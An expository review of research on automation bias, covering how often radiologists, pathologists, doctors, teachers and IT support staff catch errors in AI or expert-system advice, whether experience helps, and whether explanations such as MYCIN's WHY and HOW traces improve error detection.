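Someone who follows a wrong instruction when the gauge beside it is right may not have looked at the gauge, or may have read it correctly and decided that the computer was more likely to be right. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first case weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. The difference matters for prevention because a larger gauge would help only in the first case.

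Skitka tested the two explanations with three sets of written scenarios, again using students. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, with different stated reliabilities, such as 50 percent for the computer and 80 percent for the gauges. If people discount evidence because it doesn't come from a computer, the students should have favoured the computer even with both readings in front of them.

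On average, the students favored neither the computer nor the gauges. Their mean score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), and they mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. The averages were −0.01 for 69 students in a scenario about a car engine and 0.04 for 61 students in one about a nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that the students at the simulator had followed wrong instructions because they hadn't looked at the gauges.

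This is an inference from a different task, since nobody recorded where the students at the simulator were looking. In the aircraft scenario, the average score was near zero because some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, and the two groups cancelled out. The most common scores were about a third of the way towards each end of the scale. The students were also told how reliable each source was, which made the choice close to arithmetic, and they had no joystick to distract them.

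The scenarios also suggested a third possible cause, a preference for acting. In the reactor case, students tended to follow whichever source pointed to an emergency shutdown. They averaged 0.36 when that was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. In the simulator experiments, the aid's wrong instructions usually called for action when the gauges gave no reason to act, so some of those errors may have come from this preference rather than from anything to do with computers.

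Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, found evidence that some people barely examine the advice they are given. Of 71 people who received incorrect advice from an expert system, 36 agreed with it every time and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less when questioned, and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra explained this by saying that they had judged the adviser instead of the advice. The explanation draws on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people judge a message's arguments if they are able and willing to think about them, and otherwise rely on simpler cues, such as who is giving the message.

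The recall scores are better evidence than the reports of effort, because people can be wrong about how hard they tried. But some people may not have understood the cases well enough to see a difficulty or remember the details, which could also explain both results.

*Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) reports an earlier experiment with 84 people, who thought expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was written as if-then rules and supposedly came from an expert system. The experiment measured opinions about advisers, not whether anyone accepted a wrong answer. Together with the later study, it suggests that the two explanations overlap, because people who think highly of the computer have less reason to check its advice.

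There is much less direct evidence of people looking and then discounting what they saw. The pilots who shut down the wrong engine may be an example, but the 75 percent figure does not show how many of them had read the other indicators. Asking them afterwards might not have settled this, because pilots describing their decisions in the 1998 study tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there.

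The airline pilots on the flight to San Antonio fit neither explanation well. All ten who had the automatic version looked at the weather radar, and nine looked at alternatives, so a larger or brighter display of the storms would probably not have stopped the four who chose the eastern route. Those four had rejected the western detour because of some turbulence near its end, but did not judge the computer's route as strictly.

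## How often professionals catch errors in recent AI advice, and whether experience helps

Early experiments with professionals were often small, like the flight-planning study, which had ten pilots per version. More recently, researchers have shown wrong advice to radiologists, pathologists, family doctors, teachers and computer support staff. The share who overcame it ranged from none in one group to nearly nine in ten in another.

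Most of these studies report accuracy instead of a detection rate. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis and replaces it with another wrong one has detected the error but still counts as inaccurate, so her detection rate is at least as high as her accuracy when the advice is wrong. Interpreting that accuracy also requires comparing it with her accuracy on the same cases without advice.

### Radiologists and pathologists

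Later researchers often start from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a grade attributed to an AI. When the suggested grade was correct, they agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists still chose the correct grade 19.8 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8 percent, and the very experienced 45.5 percent.

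In that experiment the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a real program makes. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes their program made on its own. Eight pathologists from different French hospitals diagnosed 115 biopsies, mostly from the larynx, once with the program and once without it, at least two weeks apart. The program classified each slide as normal tissue, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (both precancerous), or invasive carcinoma.

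The program missed six of the 39 carcinomas, which is the most dangerous kind of mistake. The eight pathologists made the correct diagnosis in 29 of their 48 readings of those six slides, or 60 percent. On the other 33 slides, where the program correctly reported a carcinoma, they overruled it about 6 percent of the time, always in favour of high-grade dysplasia.

On balance the program helped. Across 312 readings (eight pathologists, 39 slides), the pathologists missed about 54 carcinomas without the program and 35 with it. The program had also missed the carcinoma in 19 of those 35 readings, and in five of the 19 the same pathologist had found it when working alone. Those five are the likeliest cases of harm from the advice, although a pathologist may read a difficult slide differently the second time. Over all four classes, the published figures imply that the pathologists alone and the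 program alone were each right about 64 percent of the time, and that together they were right 69 percent of the time. This meets Lehner's condition for a worthwhile check, which few of the pairs described so far have met.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 20 radiology residents, who are doctors still in training. ChatGPT wrote 15 breast cases as text, and two radiologists checked and corrected them. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and the researchers made about half of the estimates wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the correct next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, 77.3 percent of the time with a correct estimate and 45.3 percent with a wrong one. On malignant cases, their accuracy was 92 percent with a correct estimate and 48 percent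 with a wrong one. For residents in their fourth or fifth year, a wrong estimate made almost no difference (90.7 percent against 89.3).

These senior residents did far better against wrong advice than the very experienced radiologists of 2023, but they are unlikely to be better at reading breast images. They worked from written descriptions instead. A description of a suspicious lump contains most of the answer, so a resident who understands it can see that an AI estimate of 15 percent must be wrong. A radiologist with only the image has to find the lump and judge its edges, and she may accept a suggested grade while she is still unsure. If this explains the gap, a detection rate depends as much on how plainly the other evidence contradicts the advice as on the person checking it.

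### Autism clinicians, family doctors and computer support staff

The most extreme result comes from one of the smallest samples. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a program they had built, which underlines the sentences in a child's notes that match the criteria for autism and then suggests a decision. Twenty-one clinicians each reviewed two children with the program and two without. When the program's suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had not finished their medical training got none of four decisions right, while those who had finished got four of six right. By an exact test, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

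One of the two cases with a wrong suggestion accidentally tested how closely the clinicians read the notes. The researchers meant to remove every diagnosis from the notes but missed a sentence stating that the child had autism. The program suggested that the child did not. Two of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion got the case right. Three of the six who worked without the program also got it right, and the other three got it wrong even though the notes stated the diagnosis. Some clinicians may have ignored the sentence because they had been told to decide for themselves.

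A doctor can also agree with a wrong diagnosis without being influenced by it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounts for this by comparing consultations in which physicians saw an AI assistant's diagnoses with consultations in which the assistant produced diagnoses but they were hidden. Thirteen Spanish family physicians interviewed simulated patients by voice in 260 deliberately difficult consultations. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 percent of the time when it was shown and 38.8 percent of the time when it was hidden.

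Without the comparison with hidden suggestions, all 55.8 percent would have looked like automation bias. The comparison suggests that most of those errors would have happened anyway, because the case misled the physician and the AI in the same way. The remaining 17 percentage points may reflect the effect of seeing the AI's suggestions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant seemed to help. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, which included the correct one 74.6 percent of the time with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. This comparison favoured the assistant because physicians without it could not look anything up. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the assistant.

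Outside medicine, Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied 153 computer support staff at a large Indian technology company. When employees report a technical problem in a "ticket", the staff look for the right set of instructions among more than 7,000. A new tool compared the wording of the ticket with these instructions, listed the closest matches, and carried out whichever one the worker picked. The experimenters made sure the list always included the correct instructions.

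The tool's first suggestion was correct for 90.2 percent of tickets. When it was wrong, the staff found the right instructions 37 percent of the time. When it was correct, they failed to choose it 16 percent of the time, usually because they gave up on the tool and left the ticket for somebody to handle by hand. Overall, they had the right instructions for 79.6 percent of tickets, 10.6 percentage points lower than if they had always accepted the first suggestion.

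| Who was checking | Right when the advice was correct | Right when the advice was wrong | Right with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists, mammograms | about 80% | 19.8% | – |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | about 80% | 24.8% | – |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | about 80% | 45.5% | – |
| Radiology residents in years 1–3, written breast cases | 77% | 45% | – |
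| Radiology residents in years 4–5, written breast cases | 91% | 89% | – |
| Pathologists, slides with carcinoma | 94% | 60% | 83% |
| Autism clinicians still in training | 69% | 0% (of 4 decisions) | 65% |
| Autism clinicians with training completed | 56% | 67% (of 6 decisions) | 68% |
| Computer support staff, choice of instructions | 84% | 37% | – |

The second-to-last column is hard to interpret because the last one is mostly empty. Even the pathologists' 83 percent covers all the carcinoma slides, including the easier ones that the program got right. Without the program, they might have done little better than 60 percent on the six slides it missed.

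### Teachers and the AI label

People also fail to correct mistakes that come from other people. To isolate the effect of AI, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, changed only the supposed source of an error. They showed teachers a piece of student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. Some teachers believed the score came from an AI, and others believed it came from a person. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from an objective rating.

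When the score was too harsh, teachers' corrected marks were 22 percent further from the fair mark if the score was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a person. A gap of ten points when correcting a person would be about twelve when correcting an AI, so most of the shortfall was ordinary reluctance to change a mark that someone else had given. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The headline of Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore too broad, because it is true only of the harsh scores.

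More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, far more than in any of the medical studies. Because the labels were assigned at random, this study is also the best evidence that the word "AI" can itself weaken a check. The reason for the effect is less certain. Teachers who saw a harsh AI score rated the AI as more able and more responsible, and in the researchers' analysis these ratings accounted for over half of the effect. But the ratings were not randomly assigned, and teachers may have rated the AI highly because they had already let its score stand.

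### Physicians who did not learn from results

A professional who can't judge advice when it arrives may still find out later that it was wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with practising physicians. An AI had classified invented patients as highly sensitive or barely sensitive to an invented medicine. The medicine actually worked equally well in both groups, and the physicians treated patients one at a time and saw each result, so they could learn that the classification was wrong.

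The physicians continued to trust the classification. In the second experiment, the medicine helped no one, and they did not notice that either. Vinas and colleagues note that earlier studies found the same weakness in the general public.

Medical knowledge could not help the physicians much here because the medicine was imaginary. They had to compare recovery rates between two groups, which is a statistical problem. A doctor in practice faces something similar when a program recommends a treatment too new for her to have a view of it. She cannot use her expertise to check the recommendation, and the results of this experiment suggest that she will be slow to learn from her own patients whether it is right.

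### Errors that the AI does not mention

In the studies so far, participants received advice that they could accept or reject. Omission errors are harder to study because someone has to know what the tool failed to report. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by using published social science papers in which they had already found coding mistakes. They divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team a paper, its data, its code and seven hours to reproduce certain results, look for errors, and propose further tests of the paper's claims.

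Some teams worked without AI, others could use ChatGPT however they liked, and a third group had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper or the code themselves.

| | No AI (33 teams) | With ChatGPT's help (35 teams) | Led by ChatGPT (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

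A major error was one that could change the paper's conclusions, such as a mistake in the variables being analyzed. Teams using ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). They found slightly more of the minor errors, but that difference was not significant. They also did not report more false errors, so they had not spent the day on false leads from ChatGPT.

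The most likely reason is that these teams looked less closely themselves. In discussion groups some months later, their members described giving small jobs to ChatGPT while keeping the thinking for themselves. They also said it had sped up their work, although they had reproduced the results no faster than the teams without it. But everyone knew which condition they were in, so researchers without AI may have tried harder out of professional pride. Teams that used Stata, a statistics program, and had no AI did much better than all the others, so the advantage of working without AI may not hold for every kind of researcher. The teams used 2024 ChatGPT models, and Brodeur and colleagues regard the results of the teams led by ChatGPT as a lower bound on what AI can do.

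Levy and colleagues found a related pattern in 2021, when clinicians used a model to help mark the medical terms in patients' notes. The clinicians corrected many of the model's errors but took less initiative in adding terms it had missed. A detection rate based only on the model's suggestions would have left out those missed terms and overstated how well the clinicians checked its work.

### Whether experience protects

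In the medical studies that compared junior and senior people, the senior ones usually resisted wrong advice better. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, which helps to separate better judgement from general suspicion. A rough estimate of d′ counts every wrong answer given after wrong advice as an acceptance of that advice. By this estimate, d′ in the mammography experiment was about 0, no better than chance, for the least experienced radiologists, about 0.2 for the moderately experienced and about 0.7 for the very experienced. In Atman's written cases, it was 0.6 for junior residents and 2.6 for senior ones.

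The residents' confidence ratings are consistent with this. On a scale from 1 to 5, the senior residents' typical confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when the estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong. For the junior residents, it was 4 when the estimate was right and 3 when it was wrong. The senior residents trusted the correct estimates more than the junior residents did, so they had not simply become more sceptical of AI.

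The French pathologists offer a few individual examples. When the program missed a carcinoma, a recently qualified pathologist and another with no specialty in head and neck disease accepted its answer of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. Two head and neck specialists also missed carcinomas but diagnosed high-grade dysplasia, one after rejecting the program's milder answer. Their mistakes were less serious because a patient with high-grade dysplasia would not receive a clean result, but a detection rate would count all four pathologists' errors equally. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues do not claim more than these cases can support.

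These results don't establish that experience protects people from wrong AI advice in particular, because junior doctors know less with or without a program. In Atman's study, the junior residents put only 57.3 percent of cases in the right BI-RADS group even when the AI's estimate was correct. No group worked without AI, so we can't tell how much of the residents' trouble with wrong estimates came from deference and how much from ignorance. Leroy's study did include cases without the program. On those, trainees were right 65 percent of the time and trained clinicians 68 percent, yet the trainees did much worse than the clinicians when the advice was wrong. This difference suggests deference, but it comes from only four decisions, too few to be good evidence.

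Other results suggest that more expertise does not always mean better checking. In the 1998 simulator study, the more experienced pilots missed more of the problems that the automation did not report. Among the Greek teachers, those with postgraduate degrees were among the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, as were younger teachers and those who felt confident with technology. The finding about younger teachers fits the pattern from medicine, but the one about postgraduate degrees does not. Perhaps teachers gain a firm sense of what a piece of work deserves only through years of marking, which a postgraduate degree does not provide.

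### Why the middle group did best in computer support

Allen and Choudhury expected the benefit of AI advice to rise with experience and then fall. They reasoned that experience would make people better at judging advice, quickly at first and then more slowly, but also surer of themselves and less willing to take it. At some point, the growing reluctance would outweigh the gains in ability.

Each worker handled four tickets with the new tool and, in most cases, the same four by hand. Overall, staff resolved about the same share of tickets with the tool (70 percent) as without it (68 percent). But staff with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool, the most experienced (ten years or more) did about the same, and the least experienced (up to three years) did worse. The same pattern appeared in statistical tests that did not assume its shape, and among staff of a single grade,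 who all drew on the same pool of tickets.

The curve came mainly from tickets on which the tool was right. The newest and most senior staff rejected more of its correct suggestions than mid-career staff did, so the result doesn't show that mid-career staff are the best at catching AI errors.

New and senior staff seem to have given up on tickets for different reasons. New staff gave up on tickets that took their colleagues about nine minutes longer to solve than the ones they attempted, which suggests that they couldn't tell whether the suggestion was right. Senior staff gave up on tickets that were no harder than the rest. More experienced staff were more likely to resolve the tickets they attempted, although this result fell just short of statistical significance in the strictest version of the analysis. Staff also chose which tickets to attempt, so the comparison supports the explanation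 but doesn't prove it.

In interviews, senior staff said that the tool showed them only a short label for each solution, such as an instruction to start a group of servers, and then carried it out without showing them the steps. "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook," one of them said. They knew how the company's systems depended on one another and that they would have to answer for a crash. The pilots in 1998 who felt more accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but here accountability led people to reject advice that was correct nine times out of ten. This may be because a pilot can look at another instrument, whereas these workers had no quick way to check the tool and could only trust it or do the job by hand.

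The caution was partly reasonable. If a wrong command can bring down a server that thousands of people use, an experienced worker should reject a suggestion on fairly weak evidence. The experiment counted only whether a ticket was resolved, not whether a mistaken fix damaged something else, so some of the "errors" in the figures were sensible precautions. Nobody had told the staff how accurate the tool was. The most senior people in the study had 15 years' experience and were no older than about 35, so the curve doesn't cover the end of a long career.

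### Experts who reject correct advice

Experts can also dismiss a program because it disagrees with them. In *Are Users Threatened by Credibility Assessment Systems?*, Elkins, Dunbar and colleagues (2013) recruited 134 polygraph examiners and 44 people from Frontex, the European Union's border agency, all of whom judge for a living whether people are telling the truth. Each used an expert system for detecting deception and made a judgement, which the system immediately contradicted.

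Elkins and colleagues suspected that experts ignore such systems because being contradicted in their own field threatens their self-image. Psychologists have found that people take unwelcome information more calmly after affirming their worth in an unrelated area, so the researchers had some of the examiners do this beforehand. These examiners became more objective about the system but no more accurate. The result supports the idea that defensiveness influences what experts think of a program, but it gives little reason to expect that removing the defensiveness would improve their decisions.

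Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, measured how much less weight doctors give to an AI prediction than to a urine test. They surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians about patients who might have a urinary tract infection. Each physician estimated the chance of infection, saw new evidence, and estimated again. For some the evidence was an AI prediction, and for others it was the result of a dipstick, a paper strip dipped in urine. The researchers made the two equally accurate.

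The physicians changed their estimates 41 percent less for the AI than for the dipstick. If the dipstick would have moved a physician's estimate from 40 to 60 percent, the AI would have moved it to only about 52 percent. Roughly a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. According to records, these physicians' clinics used less technology, but the physicians practised and prescribed much like their colleagues, so they were not obviously better or worse doctors.

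Physicians who did use the AI made other mistakes. They treated its positive and negative results as equally informative when they weren't. When a second signal only repeated the AI's result, they counted it again, which is the double counting that Amin and colleagues modelled. The result in this survey was more antibiotic prescriptions. A doctor can therefore give an AI too little weight on average and still be misled by it.

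The Danish doctors trusted a signal less when it came from an AI than when it came from a dipstick, a familiar tool that doctors have used for years. The Greek teachers corrected a harsh score less when it came from an AI than when it came from an unknown person. These findings are compatible because the AI was compared with such different alternatives. Anyone asking whether professionals trust AI too much therefore needs to specify the alternative.

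Correct advice may also go unused in open-ended diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases and those without it scored 74 percent, while the model alone scored 92 percent. Some of the physicians with access probably saw a good answer and rejected it, but others may never have seen one because they asked the model a poor question or left out part of the case.

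### How far the figures apply to ordinary work

Wrong advice was far more common in several of these experiments than it would be in any program a hospital kept using. About half of the AI's estimates were wrong in Atman's study, and about a quarter of the suggestions were wrong in Leroy's. In the experiments with teachers and with invented medicines, the AI was never right. People who keep seeing errors should become suspicious, so such experiments may overstate the share of errors that professionals catch when errors are rare. The computer support study is closer to ordinary conditions. About one suggestion in ten was wrong, and the detection rate of 37 percent is among the lower ones. But the study covered only one workplace, and the staff had just an hour's training on the tool.

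Other features of the experiments lower the detection rate. The residents filled in an anonymous online form, and no patient would suffer if they were careless. Brodeur's researchers became co-authors of the paper however badly their team did. The Spanish physicians could not order a blood test or a scan, which is how doctors often discover that a first diagnosis was wrong. Nobody could ask a colleague. Since some experimental conditions raise the detection rate and others lower it, no simple correction would turn an experimental rate into a rate for a hospital ward.

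Several of the teams also had an interest in the tool. Leroy's and Bellahsen-Harrar's teams had built the programs they tested, and one of the organisations behind the pathology paper is a company, Tribun Health. Developers deserve some credit for reporting that their own program misled people, and I find those results easier to believe than the favourable ones. Developers are more likely to influence results through their choice of cases and comparison, as in the study where the Spanish physicians had nothing to consult when the assistant was off.

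Sánchez alone chose and appraised the studies for his review. He rates most of the evidence that AI harms clinicians' judgement as a "signal", meaning that it comes from single studies or from designs with serious limits. This evidence includes a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI. He rates the evidence of benefit in some image-reading tasks more highly because it includes large randomized trials with real patients. In the MASAI trial of 105,934 women in Sweden, radiologists who read mammograms with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would have revealed many of the misses, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

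Radiologists in the Swedish trial may well have deferred to the AI, as radiologists did in the 2023 experiment. If so, the AI was right often enough to more than make up for the errors they accepted from it. The trial's published results do not include the number of AI errors the radiologists caught.

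## Whether explanations help experts spot errors

The computer support staff in India complained that their tool showed only a short label for each solution, not the steps behind it. MYCIN's developers had tried to avoid that problem from the start. Whenever the program asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see why it needed the answer, or HOW to see how it had reached an earlier conclusion. A doctor who doubted the advice could then check the reasoning for a faulty step.

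### Asking MYCIN why and how

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes an exchange about bacteria in a patient's blood. MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY. MYCIN displayed its current goal, which was to determine the organism's category, and the facts it had already established, which were that the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, rule 37 would add strong evidence (0.8) that the organism was one of the Enterobacteriaceae.

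The user typed WHY again and learned that MYCIN would use the category in rule 3 to identify the organism. The user then asked HOW the program had reached its conclusion about oxygen. MYCIN had inferred it from rule 27, which gave 0.8 for an organism that can live with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that lives without it. Finally, the user asked where the Gram stain result had come from. MYCIN answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

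A doctor could use these answers to find several kinds of mistake. If the laboratory had since found that the organism couldn't grow in oxygen, she would see that rule 27 had led the program to a wrong conclusion. If she had misread the slip about the stain, the last answer would prompt her to reread it.

MYCIN could answer WHY and HOW questions because it kept a record of every goal it pursued, the rules it tried, and the condition that made each unsuccessful rule fail. WHY moved up this record and HOW moved down. The developers built all the rules from 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English on demand. The doctor therefore read the rule that the program had actually run. A language model's written rationale may not describe how the model reached its answer, because the rationale is just more text from the same model.

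Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* includes another case that shows how useful the record could be. MYCIN asked whether a patient with meningitis was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The user said no. From this answer MYCIN concluded with certainty that the patient's immune system was not suppressed, and from that, also with certainty, that the patient had not received corticosteroids, which suppress it. It never asked about steroids, so it did not apply rule 543, which would have added to the evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria.

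When the user later asked whether MYCIN had considered steroids, the program named the rule and the condition that had failed. Further questions led back to the answer about whether the patient was a compromised host. If the patient had been taking steroids, a doctor with the drug chart could have found the error quickly.

### The reason behind a rule

Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules, and was surprised at how little MYCIN's explanations could help them. MYCIN could show which rule it was using, but nobody had recorded why the rule held.

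One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline for a child under eight. The rule omits the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can decide that a child's life matters more than stained teeth, while one who knows only the rule must either obey it or ignore it. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of Clancey's analysis, observes that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about its justification. Doctors now use doxycycline, a drug in the same family as tetracycline, to treat even young children for Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection that can kill quickly.

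Researchers distinguished three types of explanation. A trace lists the facts and rules that led to a conclusion, such as the fact that the patient is six and the rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. A justification gives the reason for the rule, in this case that tetracycline can damage young children's teeth. A strategy explanation gives the program's plan for the order of its steps, such as checking for anything that has weakened the patient's defences before concluding that the usual bacteria are responsible.

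MYCIN could explain its advice only with a trace of the rules it had used. It often had no strategy to explain, because it tried the rules on a topic in the order people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, that could simply be because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first, but a doctor might have thought that alcoholism was the more important clue.

Adding justifications was difficult. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or gave a reason slowly and tentatively. Clancey wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation for a rule about alcoholism was that an alcoholic may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, carrying bacteria into the lungs, and is less able to fight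 them off. Most rules supported only one such step, so the reader had to supply the others, such as how the bacteria got from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

An explanation can also satisfy people without being true. For a long time, medical students learned that glucose in the spinal fluid is low in bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat it. Biologists have discredited this explanation, but it is easy to remember. Clancey concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it connects with ideas they already have. A false explanation can do that too, which is a serious problem if the reader is supposed to be looking for errors.

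### Auditors and insolvency specialists

The first experiments mostly tested whether explanations made people accept advice. The builders wanted to know this because professionals were not using programs that the builders believed were good.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system that diagnosed auditing problems and explained its advice with traces, justifications and descriptions of its strategy. The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most. We would expect this from Clancey's analysis, since a justification gives the reasons behind the system's rules, which a trace leaves out.

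The experiment measured how the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions changed. It did not test whether they could tell sound conclusions from unsound ones, so it gives no detection rate. Ye and Johnson expected the results to apply to other fields where judgements have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields, a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer is especially dangerous because the error may go undiscovered for years.

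*The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (Arnold, Herbert and colleagues, 2006) reported a larger experiment with a fully working system. The participants were 146 insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers and 82 more junior. They could read definitions and general explanations while entering the facts of a case, and explanations of the recommendation after it appeared.

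The junior staff made more use of definitions and of the explanations available during data entry. The senior staff more often waited for the recommendation and then asked how the system had reached it, as someone checking it would. But the more of these explanations they read, the more closely they followed the recommendation. Across the whole experiment, people were more likely to follow the system when explanations were available.

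The senior staff may have read the reasoning, found it sound and rightly agreed. Three members of the team had earlier described INSOLVE, an insolvency program they validated with 17 experts (Collier, Leech and Clark, 1999, *A validated expert system for decision making in corporate recovery*). If the advice in the experiment was of similar quality, following it was probably sensible. However, adherence measures whether people followed a recommendation, not whether it was right. The professionals also chose how many explanations to read, and those already inclined to agree may have read more.

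The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* gives another reason to be careful with measures of approval. When a program included justifications, people rated it more highly on nearly everything, including ease of use, even though the justifications did not change how easy it was to use. Their good opinion of the explanations had raised their opinion of the whole program, and could presumably raise their opinion of a wrong answer too.

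### More acceptance can mean fewer detected errors

An explanation can make users more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it. In signal detection terms, it shifts their criterion without changing their sensitivity, so they reject fewer correct answers but also fewer wrong ones.

The table shows how this would affect the user described earlier, who has a sensitivity of about 1.8. Her program gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000. The persuasive explanation in the second row changes only her willingness to accept answers. The explanation in the third row helps her spot more of the program's errors and doesn't change how she treats its correct answers.

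| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (of 50) | Correct answers rejected (of 950) | Final correct answers if she is right 40% of the time after rejecting | Final correct answers if she is right 80% of the time after rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 95 | 907 | 959 |
| Persuasive | 28 | 48 | 932 | 963 |
| Exposes errors | 42 | 95 | 910 | 965 |

With the persuasive explanation, a user catches 56 percent of the program's errors instead of 70 percent, but she gets more answers right overall because the program is usually right and she overrides it less often. Weak problem solvers benefit much more from this explanation than from the one that exposes errors. Only users who are good at the task do better with the explanation that exposes errors, and they gain only two correct answers in 1,000.

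An experiment can find that explanations raise both acceptance of advice and overall accuracy even when they make people worse at catching errors. A developer who measures only acceptance and accuracy has good reason to prefer persuasive explanations. A hospital may prefer explanations that help staff catch more errors if those errors could kill a patient. To tell the two kinds of explanation apart, researchers need to include wrong advice and analyze the responses to it separately.

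### Experiments with faulty advice

Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) did include faulty advice in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, although their 529 participants were online workers playing a game. Each player repeatedly split a restaurant bill with two simulated companions, choosing each time between a cheap hotdog and an expensive lobster. The companions tended to copy the player's previous choice, so ordering lobster could gain the player points at first but lose them points later. An adviser called the Dining Guru recommended a dish, and some players also saw a bar chart of the points it predicted for each choice.

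The researchers made some versions of the adviser unreliable by distorting its estimates of how often the companions would copy the player. In the worst version, the estimates could be off by up to 50 percentage points in either direction, and the recommendation changed almost every round. The bar chart made this easier to notice.

Explanations had no general effect on whether players followed the advice. They raised adherence only among the quarter of players who said they knew least about such games, from about 30 to 40 percent. This probably helped those players, because even the worst version of the adviser made the best choice 60 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the average player.

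In another version of the game, players had to estimate the companions' behaviour themselves with two sliders before the adviser would recommend anything. These players followed the advice less when it was less reliable, while players with the automatic version did not. Schaffer and colleagues found no comparable benefit from explanations and concluded that explanations might not be an effective remedy for automation bias.

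They also report that explanations "led to automation bias" among the players who claimed to know the most. But these players showed a poorer grasp of what was happening in the game, and did not follow the advice any more than before. People who claimed more familiarity also did worse on a test of the rules, so the result applies to overconfident players rather than experts.

A randomized experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, is more relevant to hospitals. The researchers gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw predictions from both an ordinary AI model and a deliberately biased one,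 which might, for example, predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with highlighted image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when it gave no explanation and by 9.1 points when it did. The difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible effect of explanations ranged from slightly lowering accuracy to recovering about seven points. Explanations may have helped a little, but they didn't come close to undoing the harm, even though the highlighting could fall on irrelevant features, such as bones that looked old, which should have been a warning.

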